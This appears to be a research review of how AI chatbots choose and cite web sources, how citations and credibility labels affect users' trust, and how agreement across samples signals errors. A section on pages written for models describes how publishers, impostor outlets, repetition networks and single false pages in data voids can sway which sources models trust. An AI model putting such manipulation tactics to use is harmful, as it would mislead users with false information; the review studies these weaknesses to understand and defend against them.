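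In a separate test, the researchers put the same questions to the web mode with and without the list of trusted sites in its instructions. Including the list raised the share of citations that went to listed sites from 12% (of 1,330) to 21% (of 1,183), but about four in five still went elsewhere. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) reports a similar problem with ten news outlets its researchers had selected. Sources outside those ten received 25% of ChatGPT's citations, 62.5% of Claude's and 99.4% of Gemini's.

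A page that is not on the list may still be credible. The Icelandic list omitted Vísir as well as RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. With the list in its instructions, the model cited these two outlets 157 times. If it had followed the list more closely, it would have cited RÚV less often.

The choice of sources also changed for reasons that had little to do with the list. In the later test, RÚV received 50 citations with the list and 50 without it, but the system that the reviewers had tested earlier never cited RÚV in its 287 web answers. The earlier system's sources also leaned towards outlets with right-wing audiences, while those in the later test did not. Both tests used the same model, questions and search tool, but they were run a few days apart, and the researchers had changed how the model formatted its citations. An audit of one version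 of a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to the sources of another, even if both use the same model.

Einarsson and colleagues suggest showing readers where material comes from, having independent experts label sources, and letting users choose which sites a search may use. They say they have not tested any of these measures on users.

### What models find convincing

The model chooses which pages to follow and cite before the reader sees them. Wan and colleagues (2024) gave models of the time two web passages with opposite answers to a yes-or-no question and recorded which passage the model's answer agreed with. Adding scientific references or rewriting a passage in a neutral tone did not make it more convincing, and sometimes made it less so. Adding a sentence that said the passage was about the question helped considerably, so relevance seemed to make a passage more convincing to the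 models. However, the researchers left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models could judge each passage only by its text.

Later experiments show that the name of a source can strongly affect which information a model favours. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open models two conflicting tables of facts about invented people, places and organizations, and attributed each table to an invented source. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. This is a reasonable order if nothing else is known. But all 13 also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers, even though popularity is not the same as credibility.

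Models take account of a source's field to some extent. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend papers for a seminar from a set with equivalent content but different journal names. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers and 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Prestigious general journals did well in every field.

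A familiar outlet name can influence a model's choice of article more than the content does. In another experiment by Khan and colleagues, models chose between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing article about each of 3,855 news events. Most of the larger models preferred the left-wing and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, models chose right-wing articles more often under left-wing or centrist names. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

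Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found similar behaviour when 12 models searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared pairs of results in which one result met one fewer of the user's requirements than the other. When a model picked only one of the two, it typically chose the worse result 68% of the time if that result came from a site it favoured and the better one came from a site it tended to avoid. With the sites reversed, it chose the worse result 2% of the time. Hiding the names of the sites weakened the preference. So did filling in missing details about the items, which suggests that models use a site's reputation to infer details that are missing. An instruction that countered the models' preconceptions about sites also helped, unlike the instruction that Khan and colleagues tried. Choosing a hotel is different from deciding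 what is true, but a chatbot that searches the web has to select pages in much the same way.

A model's stated source preferences do not reliably predict which sources its answers follow. Schuster and colleagues compared the two in 195 cases, and in 38 of them the model stated a clear preference for one type of source but clearly favoured the opposite type when answering. Wan and colleagues found little connection between how convincing a model rated a passage and how often its answers agreed with that passage. If a vetting model rejects a page, it is therefore safer to remove the page before it reaches the answering model than to add a warning, which that model may ignore.

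### Pages written for models

Publishers can use these preferences to attract citations. Wan and colleagues point out that companies could edit pages to appear more often in chatbots' answers, much as they already do for search engines. They cite a 2023 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues on "generative engine optimization", which aims to get as much of a page's text as possible into an answer. An honest publisher might put a common question in a heading and answer it in the next sentence, which would also help human readers, but the same edit makes a false page more convincing to a model.

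Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could also exploit models' reliance on appearance by choosing a name close to a trusted outlet's. They found that models usually treated an outlet's different names and addresses alike if they looked similar. One model chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its abbreviated handle on X.

Repetition can also sway models. When Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting tables from a social media user and a government agency, the models tended to follow the agency. Repeating the user's table once, under the same name, reversed this preference, shifting it by 30 percentage points on average. Identical tables from two different users shifted it by 34 points, but a single table attributed to both users shifted it by only 6. The models were responding much more to repeated text than to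 the number of people who agreed. Telling them to ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore their original ranking of the sources. Further training, together with an instruction to consider credibility, removed almost four-fifths of the effect in one small model.

A network of sites that publishes the same false story many times could benefit from this weakness. Einarsson and colleagues cite a 2025 NewsGuard audit of a Kremlin-linked network that published millions of articles a year, which hardly anyone read. In the audit, leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in a third of the responses tested. NewsGuard sells ratings, so it has an interest in showing that chatbots need them. Follow-up research by Alyukov and colleagues attributed citations of such sites mainly to "data voids", questions on which few reliable pages exist, and less to general contamination of chatbots'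 sources.

When a question falls into a data void, a single false page may be enough to mislead a chatbot. Einarsson and colleagues report that in 2026 a journalist put an invented claim on a personal website, and popular chatbots were repeating it as fact within a day. Ranking sources does not help if a search finds only the false page. The system would have to recognize that the page was not good enough and decline to answer, as the curated mode did in Iceland. The risk is greater in small languages, which have fewer reliable pages on any subject.

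### Political and institutional bias

Critics object that credibility ratings present the raters' politics as neutral judgement. In the United States, the dispute has reached the courts. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), a commentary that sides firmly with the ratings company NewsGuard, links the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s action against the company to complaints from Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster. It argues that ratings are opinions, which the First Amendment protects. NewsGuard sued, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeal judges asked its lawyer how an FTC investigation and a merger settlement in the advertising industry had harmed it.

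Some evidence supports the objection. Khan and colleagues found that models preferred left-wing and centrist outlets. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* also found that when ChatGPT and Claude cited one of the ten selected outlets, it was usually the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* or CNN, and seldom Fox News, the *New York Post* or the *Washington Examiner*. These are models' preferences, not human raters', but a vetting model could share them. The lean is not universal, since the sources the Icelandic system cited leaned to the right.

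One reply is that raters who use different methods reach similar conclusions. Lin and colleagues take the agreement between their six sets of ratings as evidence of real differences in quality, but they concede that combining ratings cannot remove a bias that all the raters share. Their combined score puts the left-wing sites Daily Kos (0.41) and Raw Story (0.46) below Fox News (0.53), so it does not simply favour the left.

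Other researchers have dealt with shared bias by replacing the experts. Mohsen Mosleh of the Oxford Internet Institute and colleagues collected ratings of news sites from fact-checkers and from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By either measure, Twitter users who posted pro-Trump hashtags shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as those who posted pro-Biden hashtags. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) uses Community Notes, a system on X that labels a post as misleading only when users with diverse views agree. The system flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on the platform.

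These studies are good evidence against the claim that lower ratings for conservative sites must come from the politics of fact-checkers, but they do not show that any particular site's rating is fair. Someone running Common Dreams could still reasonably ask why one group of experts gave it 0.75 and another 0.03. Outsiders would find it harder to question NewsGuard's ratings this way, because NewsGuard lets researchers publish only five of them as examples.

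The replies also do not address a bias towards institutions. Schuster and colleagues regard trust in institutions as generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture an institution and that members of a marginalized group are sometimes more credible about their own situation than the official account. A rating system that rewards editors, references and official status would tend to miss such people. The Icelandic researchers faced a similar problem, because their reviewers were specialists in EU affairs and might have seemed sympathetic to the EU. They asked the reviewers to judge sources by editorial standards, whatever an answer's political position, but concede that the reviewers' views may still have affected which sources they trusted.

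## How citations and source labels affect users' judgement

Readers can open a cited page and compare it with the answer, or they can take the citation as a sign of reliability without opening the page. Experiments that ask people to rate their trust mostly measure the effect of seeing a link, which is small and usually positive. Experiments that record people's final decisions can also show whether the sources helped them reject wrong answers.

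### Trust ratings

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions on any subject they liked. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Participants saw either no citations, one or five, shown as bracketed numbers that revealed a web address when hovered over. The software found these pages by searching Google for the finished answer, so ChatGPT had not used them to write it. Some participants instead saw addresses taken from other people's questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might cite a page about slow cookers.

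People rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 10, averaging 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The first citation added 0.37 points, about 4% of the scale's range, and the other four together added only 0.07.

The paper reports that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is thin. In its statistical model, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, for a net gain of about 0.13. The paper does not test whether that gain could be due to chance. It compares random citations directly with no citations only for answers whose citations people had checked. Trust in those answers was slightly lower than in answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, although someone who rates one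 answer generously tends to rate the others generously too, so all the differences look more certain than they are.

The drop of 0.27 is hard to explain. A random citation looks the same as a relevant one until someone checks it, and people checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers. Checking a random citation did not lower people's trust in later answers either. Some of the drop may reflect differences between the people in the two groups.

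People who checked citations also reported less trust, but this is a correlation, and either may have caused the other. People counted as checking a citation if they moved the cursor over its number, which they could do by accident. This may partly explain why 59 of the 101 people with five citations checked at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 people with a single citation.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment in spring 2024, with 4,927 people chosen to match the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read the same nine AI summaries, collected from Google, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group of 785 saw the summaries with clickable links, and another of 814 saw them without links. People rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each summary was, and the researchers averaged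 the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

Links raised the trust score by 0.09 points, or 1.5% of the scale, and people's willingness to share the summary with a friend by 0.12. A third group read a short text, adapted from Google's own, about how its AI search works and draws on "high-quality web results". This text was the same for every answer and had no effect on average trust.

Li and Aral replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one in some of the summaries. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, too little to distinguish from zero. People didn't react even when the bad link was in the first summary, which they spent the most time on. Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are wrong or invented. But the other links in each summary still worked, so the experiment shows only that people overlook one bad link among several. Trust might have fallen more if every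 link had been invented.

One of Google's own mistakes provides better evidence. A Google summary listed higher spending and lower taxes among government policies to fight inflation. These are remedies for deflation, and the summary cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", so anyone who read the title could have spotted the error. Yet links clearly raised trust on only three of the nine questions, including this one.

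In June 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues tested confidence and source indicators on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly (*When Should I Trust This?*, October 2026). Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot explained how to care for a snake plant, solved a physics problem or gave the dose of a blood pressure drug, and its answer was either right or wrong. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. The screenshot had one of five indicators below or within the answer, or none at all. The indicators were a confidence label, a percentage, a speech bubble about confidence, source icons, and source icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed.

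These indicators made very little difference. The kind of indicator accounted for 0.2% to 0.4% of the variation in people's ratings of accuracy, trust and other qualities. Source icons alone produced the highest accuracy rating, 3.79 out of 5, but the lowest was 3.66, and no two kinds differed reliably once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. People were also poor at judging the answers, rating right ones 3.78 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63.

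The level of confidence an indicator showed affected people's ratings more than the indicator's design did. People rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 for accuracy and those marked as low confidence 3.62, a gap as large as the one between right and wrong answers. The researchers put high and low marks on right and wrong answers alike, so following the marks did not help people judge accuracy. A wrong answer marked as high confidence could look about as accurate as a right answer marked as low confidence.

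When Warren and colleagues then told people whether the answer had been right, the indicators no longer affected trust. This counts less against the indicators than it might seem to, because people ordinarily have to judge an answer before they know whether it is right, and that is when they need an indicator. A more serious limitation is that participants saw only screenshots and could not open the sources. The experiment could therefore test the effect of how source icons look, but not what people learn from reading the pages they link to.

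### Reliance on right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues followed their small study of ChatGPT users with a controlled experiment on 308 Americans in August 2024. They wanted questions that people would need help with, so they based them on surprising facts from two National Geographic Kids books and kept 12 that fewer than half of a test group had answered correctly. Each question had two possible answers. One was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

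Each participant answered eight of these questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The researchers prepared the explanations with ChatGPT and took the sources from Perplexity. All the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate.

The table shows how often people's final answers matched Theta's. The last two columns give the calculated share of correct final answers for a chatbot that is right half the time, as Theta was, and for one that is right 80% of the time, assuming people would treat its answers the same way.

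| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct at the end, 50% chatbot | Correct at the end, 80% chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Without any help, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the right answers were surprising and the wrong ones sounded more plausible. Sources reversed this by raising agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10, which reduced both underreliance and overreliance. An explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

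Despite the improvement, people shown sources without an explanation rejected only 31.8% of the wrong answers, and their final answers were correct 52.6% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. The best design also depends on how accurate the chatbot is. When it is right half the time, sources alone give the highest score. Above an accuracy of about 57%, adding an explanation does better, because it persuades people to accept more right answers than wrong ones. At 80%, people using any of the four designs score lower than someone who accepts every answer.

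Participants opened at least one source in 26% of the cases where they had the chance, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. Those who did spent about twice as long on the question. The pages were real and relevant, but when Theta was wrong, people who opened one still ended up with the correct answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for people who had none.

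Reading the linked pages seems to explain only part of the benefit, since nearly half of the improvement on wrong answers came from cases in which participants opened no links. Kim and colleagues suggest that sources may encourage slower and more careful thinking, and people did spend longer on a question when sources were present. But participants chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful.

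Missing sources also affected people's decisions. In written comments, 29 participants said they had gone against Theta's answer when it gave no sources, and one called their absence a "red flag". But missing sources didn't indicate a wrong answer in this experiment, since right and wrong answers lacked them equally often. A chatbot that cites sources for only some of its answers could lead these people to reject correct answers that have none.

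### Contradictions within an explanation

Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. On the Brazil question, Theta answered yes, then gave the country's population as about 213 million, roughly half the continent's population of about 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

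The evidence is limited because Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, rather than inserting them. Those three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways, such as having correct answers that were easier to guess. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also reject a right answer because of a contradiction in its explanation.

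The researchers suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. That could help, since 70% of people accepted the answer even though the explanations were short and the researchers expected most readers to be able to spot the contradiction. One in a long answer about tax law would be much harder to notice.

### Why the results differ

Li and Aral warn that links create unearned trust, while Kim and colleagues found that sources help people judge answers. The two results are compatible because the experiments gave people different sources and different tasks.

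| Experiment | Sources | What people could do with them | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Relevant or random pages | See the web address | Trust in the answer |
| Li and Aral | Google's links, sometimes with one bad link | Open the page | Trust and willingness to share |
| Warren and colleagues | Icons in a screenshot | Look at the icons | Perceived accuracy, trust and overall impression |
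| Kim and colleagues | Three real and relevant pages | Open the page | Final answers, confidence and ratings |

The effect of sources on trust can look very different depending on the measure, even within one experiment. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources reduced agreement with its answers by 10 percentage points. But it also raised people's rating of how well Theta had justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, raised their confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43, and made them less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. From these ratings alone, Kim and colleagues might have concluded that sources make people trust wrong answers. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because it came from people who had found the right answer, but more than two thirds of these final answers were still wrong.

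The quality of the sources matters just as much. Readers who opened one of Theta's links on a wrong answer had a good chance of finding the correct fact, while those who hovered over a random citation learned only that the address looked odd. Real chatbots fall between the two, since their links usually lead to a relevant page, but that page often doesn't contain the claim. The result from Kim and colleagues is therefore probably close to the best that ordinary links can achieve. They also warn that broken or useless sources might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

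How often people check sources also depends on the setting. In the earlier ChatGPT study by Kim and colleagues, participants thought aloud as they worked and opened sources in 64% of cases, more than twice the rate in the online experiment. People who know that a researcher is watching may check more than they would at home. Online participants paid a fixed fee have much less reason to check than someone asking about their own medicine.

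Neither Ding and colleagues nor Li and Aral tested whether people trusted accurate answers more than inaccurate ones. Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment asked their own questions, and nobody recorded whether the answers were right. Most of the summaries in Li and Aral's experiment dealt with disputed policies. If most of the answers were right, a small rise in trust might have been an improvement.

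### Making sources easier to check

People say they want to check answers but find it a chore. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025, and 96% said they verified answers at least some of the time, most often by searching online or reviewing the chatbot's sources. Only 14 said they always did. The researchers also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, who preferred sources that expand within the answer to ones that open in a separate window. They liked seeing the exact passage behind a claim because it saved effort and could reveal that the chatbot had made something up. One said they would probably skip the sources when in a rush.

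He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, compared four ways of arranging the same sources. They asked 372 people to write a short essay on a disputed question, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care, using a chatbot that searched the web. The sources appeared in a list that people had to expand, in cards that popped up under the cursor, in a list below each answer, or in a sidebar, level with the sentences that cited them. Each card gave the page's title, its website and a snippet of text.

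The way sources were displayed had no significant effect on how much people trusted the chatbot or how transparent they found it, but it did change how much they read. People with the folded list opened sources 4.5 times on average and spent 69 seconds reading them, while people with the pop-up cards opened them 1.2 times and read for 23 seconds. The cards gave the easiest preview but led to the least reading, perhaps because the snippet seemed to be enough. Relying on the snippet saves time if it contains the claim, but could mislead people if it only shows that the page is on the right subject.

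The sidebar helped with long lists of sources. He and Liu had a language model grade the essays for critical thinking, including how well they combined sources and weighed evidence. When the chatbot gave few citations, people using the sidebar scored lower than those using the folded list. Their scores improved as the chatbot gave more citations, and the estimates suggest that they caught up at around 20. A typical session had about 26. The researchers tested many combinations of layout and skill, so some of these results may be due to chance. They also required everyone to cite at least four sources, which ordinary users don't have to do.

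Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, went further and built a tool that unfolds a citation step by step. It works on answers to scientific questions:

1. The reader clicks on a sentence, and the tool splits it into separate claims.
2. For each claim, coloured bars show how many passages in the cited papers support it and how many contradict it.
3. The reader opens the bars to see the passages themselves.
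4. A button opens the paper at the highlighted passage, next to a note on how it bears on the claim.
5. If the passage relies on another paper, the reader can unfold that citation too and see the relevant excerpt.

The second step uses every paper cited in the answer, including those attached to other sentences, so a reader can find a contradiction they would miss by checking only the sentence's own citation. The fifth step deals with a common problem in research, where a paper mentions a finding only in passing and the evidence is elsewhere.

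Fifteen graduate and medical students used this tool for one claim and a chatbot that answers questions about papers for another. They had ten minutes with each, then rewrote the claim from memory to fit the evidence. A specialist who did not know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average grade of 4.00 with the new tool and 2.87 with the chatbot. The grades for factual correctness were 4.13 and 3.07. One participant said that with the chatbot they had to think of the opposing questions themselves, while the new tool made it easier to see both sides.

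Participants also remembered more of the evidence, answering 51% of a quiz correctly compared with 17%, although the researchers had taken the quiz items from the new tool's list of passages. The experiment measured how well people understood the evidence for a claim, not whether they were more likely to reject a false answer, and 15 students used to reading papers are a poor guide to the general public. The tool also relies on a language model to sort the passages. In a preliminary check, the model was mostly accurate at separating support from contradiction but less accurate at recognizing which passages relied on other papers.

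### Highlighting doubtful claims

Colour can show readers which part of an answer to check first. Li and Aral showed 817 people Google's summaries with some statements highlighted in green, meaning that Google had found similar content online, and others in orange, meaning that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The researchers chose the highlighted statements themselves. The highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on the seven-point scale, a larger change than the increase from links. People also spent about five seconds less on each summary, so the colours don't seem to have prompted closer reading.

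The paper states that highlighting lowers trust whether the system's confidence is high or low, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Some summaries had both green and orange highlighting and others had only orange, but none had only green. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. Green may well have raised trust, but by less than the orange next to it lowered it.

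Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, found the opposite effect in two experiments with 208 people. In the first, 104 IBM employees read an answer about the films Beyoncé had starred in, next to a source text they were told to treat as accurate. About half the answer was wrong. The employees saw the answer first without colours and then in six marked versions, some of which used a scale from red for false to green for true. They preferred the version that coloured every phrase, found it easier to check than the plain text, and trusted the system more.

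It was reasonable for trust to rise even though half the answer was wrong. Do and colleagues asked how much people trusted the system that had produced the answer, and a system that marks its own mistakes in red deserves more trust than one that leaves them unmarked. Li and Aral asked about the response itself, so orange marks counted against it. The marks that Do and colleagues used were also correct, because the researchers had added them by hand, whereas an automatic system would sometimes colour a false phrase green.

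Neither experiment recorded what people did with the answers. Warren and colleagues cite one that did, *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, in which highlighting uncertain text made people follow fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

### Labels about the quality of the sourcing

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested explicit statements about how well an answer was sourced. They showed crowd workers two answers to the same question and asked which they trusted more. One answer drew on relevant passages and covered the question well, while the other came from the model's memory alone or covered only one side of the subject. The workers then saw the same pair with truthful notes. A note might warn that an answer had "no traceable origin", list the passages behind it, or name the points it had left out.

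Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. The notes helped, but workers still failed to choose the better answer 45% of the time. Some preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Others, with some justification, dismissed sources on questions of taste, such as which Marvel film is best.

The experiment was small, and its design favoured the notes. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 60% of the judgements. They answered the same question twice in a row, with a note in between that largely revealed which answer was worse, so some may have changed their choice because they thought the researchers expected it. Because the notes were always truthful, the experiment can't show how people would respond to a label that is sometimes wrong.

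These notes also describe whether an answer has sources and how much it covers, not whether a source is credible. The "source labels" that Warren and colleagues tested were only icons showing that sources existed. Neither experiment shows what people would do with a credibility rating next to each link.

Users could easily give such a rating too much weight. If a chatbot had shown the flags from the Icelandic test of web sources, a reader who rejected every flagged answer would mostly have rejected answers in which reviewers found nothing made up. A useful experiment would therefore have to include right answers with poorly rated sources and wrong answers with highly rated ones, and record which answers people believed.

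## What several answers to one question can reveal

Readers have to open a cited page to check an answer against it, but they can compare two answers to the same question without opening anything else. If the answers disagree, what readers can conclude depends on where the answers came from.

### Samples, models and defensible answers

A system can put the same question to one model several times and show the answers. If the answers give different years for a treaty, each is at least partly a guess. The system can also show answers from different models. If one model gives 1887 and another 1889, at least one is wrong, even if each gives the same year every time.

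Some questions have several defensible answers, because the wording is ambiguous or because people disagree. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) uses "Who invented the lightbulb?" as an example of a factual question with a nuanced answer, and a request for advice on work-life balance as an example of a matter of opinion.

| Where the answers come from | What disagreement suggests | What agreement can hide |
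|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples from one model | The model is guessing | An error the model makes every time |
| Different models | At least one model is wrong, if there is only one right answer | An error the models share |
| Different readings of the question, or different positions on it | The question is ambiguous or contested | A reasonable alternative that no answer mentions |

Readers who see only a model's answers can easily misjudge why they differ or agree. A model asked for the population of Paris might give the figure for the city in one sample and for the whole metropolitan area in the next. This looks like guessing, although both figures may be right. A model that leans towards one side of a political dispute might take that side in all ten samples, which makes it look like settled fact. To show defensible alternatives properly, a system would have to state the reading or assumption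 behind each one, because counting samples does not reveal it.

### Why samples vary

How much samples differ depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the system picks each word. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives "rain" a probability of 70% and "snow" and "clear" 15% each. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, "rain" rises to 92% and the others fall to 4% each. At 2, "rain" falls to 52% and the others rise to 24% each. As the temperature approaches zero, the system chooses "rain" every time.

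A low temperature makes samples agree whether or not the answer is reliable. A model that gave two years almost equal probability would repeat the slightly likelier one, so the reader could learn nothing from its consistency. Researchers usually set the temperature themselves, often to 1, but people using a chatbot seldom know what it is. Swoopes and colleagues could not find out ChatGPT's default.

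Web search adds more variation to a chatbot's answers. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent Perplexity, SearchGPT and Gemini the same 200 queries on each of three consumer topics, such as running gear, once a day for nine days and also at ten-minute intervals. The sites they cited changed considerably between runs, although the cited pages had mostly stayed the same. Two answers may therefore differ because the model read different pages, even if it would have drawn the same conclusion from the same page.

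### Majority vote and semantic entropy

The simplest way to use several samples is a majority vote, which returns the most common answer. The share of samples that give this answer serves as a measure of confidence. If seven of ten samples give 1887, the agreement is 70%.

The majority answer can be wrong. In one test question that Swoopes and colleagues used, Keira is the oldest child in her family, Clarissa is the youngest in hers, and both have brothers. Olive, also the youngest in her family, has a sister. Which of them has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten samples the researchers drew from GPT-4 began by naming Keira, so a majority vote on the opening statements would have returned the wrong answer.

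Counting votes is easy when answers are single words or numbers. Free text is harder, because "1887" and "The two countries signed it in 1887" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, deals with this by grouping the samples by meaning. According to *OpenHalDet* (2026), a set of tests for error detectors, the software puts two samples in the same group if each implies the other, which a separate language model judges. "1887" implies "the late 1880s", but the reverse does not hold, so those two would go into different groups. The software then calculates

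H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of one group, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all the groups. *OpenHalDet* bases p on the probabilities that the model gave to the samples in the group. A simpler version, which *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses, takes p as the group's share of the samples. For ten samples about the treaty, the simpler version might give:

| Meaning | Samples | p | −p ln p |
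|---|---|---|---|
| It dates from 1887 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| It dates from 1889 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| It dates from 1901 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Semantic entropy would be 0 if all ten samples meant the same thing and 2.30 if they gave ten different years. A higher value is a stronger warning. The opening statements about Keira and Clarissa would score 0.50, out of a maximum of 0.69 for two groups, so semantic entropy would have given some warning that the majority answer was wrong.

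### Three samples of 100 questions

How much agreement can reveal depends on how a model's errors are distributed. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. It is right in 95% of samples on 80 of the questions, in 50% on another 10, and in only 5% on the last 10. A single sample is right 81.5% of the time. If a system draws three samples for each question, these are the average results:

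| Questions | Chance that a sample is right | All three right | All three wrong | Samples disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 95% | 68.59 | 0.01 | 11.40 |
| 10 | 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 7.50 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.00 | 8.57 | 1.43 |
| All 100 | 81.5% | 69.84 | 9.83 | 20.33 |

The three samples agree on about 80 of 100 questions, and on those they are right 88% of the time. When they split, the majority answer is right 72% of the time. Agreement therefore helps a user decide what to check. Someone who looks up the 20 questions on which the samples split, and gets 90% of them right, ends up with about 88 correct answers, compared with about 83 if they look up 20 questions at random.

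However, 87% of the errors that pass the agreement test come from the 10 questions that the model nearly always gets wrong. Drawing more samples would hardly help, because agreement can reveal guessing but can't distinguish a consistent error from a correct answer. With hundreds of samples per question, a system could identify all 10 coin-toss questions, but the other 90 would still show near-perfect agreement. The model would be wrong on 10 of those, so an answer with near-perfect agreement would have an 89% chance of being right.

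### How well agreement detects real errors

In tests on real models, agreement is a weaker signal than in this example. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Kaihua Ding analysed 265,000 samples from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fifty-three members of a graduate computing course had collected them, drawing 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. Some of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test. Ding also ran a smaller test on Anthropic's Claude models, drawing ten samples for each of 48 of these questions.

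| Model | Majority answer wrong, all science questions | Majority answer wrong, when at least 80% of samples agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |

Every model made fewer errors when agreement was high, but the improvement ranged from 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4 for GPT-4.1. The largest model in each family was the most consistent but not the most accurate. On 77% of the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, so agreement did little to distinguish one question from another. Ding suggests that later stages of training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right.

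Some of the agreement depended on the order of the answer options rather than their content. Ding put the options for 48 questions in different orders and sampled again. GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Both models tended to avoid option D, whatever it contained. A few questions also seemed ambiguous or seemed to have the wrong answer marked as correct, which would make the models look more confidently wrong than they were.

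Agreement was usually more informative on AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on the four-option science questions. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.31 to 0.59 for mathematics and 0.20 to 0.38 for science. A model guessing among a thousand numbers will seldom repeat a wrong guess, but with four options it often will. In the 100-question example, having a thousand possible answers would remove the 1.25 wrong agreements on the coin-toss questions, but it would raise the reliability of agreement only from 88% to 89% because the steady errors would remain.

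GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and Ding's main experiment did not include models trained to reason at length before they answer, which now lead the field. Newer models make fewer errors on such questions. But if better training mostly removes guesses, mistakes that a model repeats across its answers could make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

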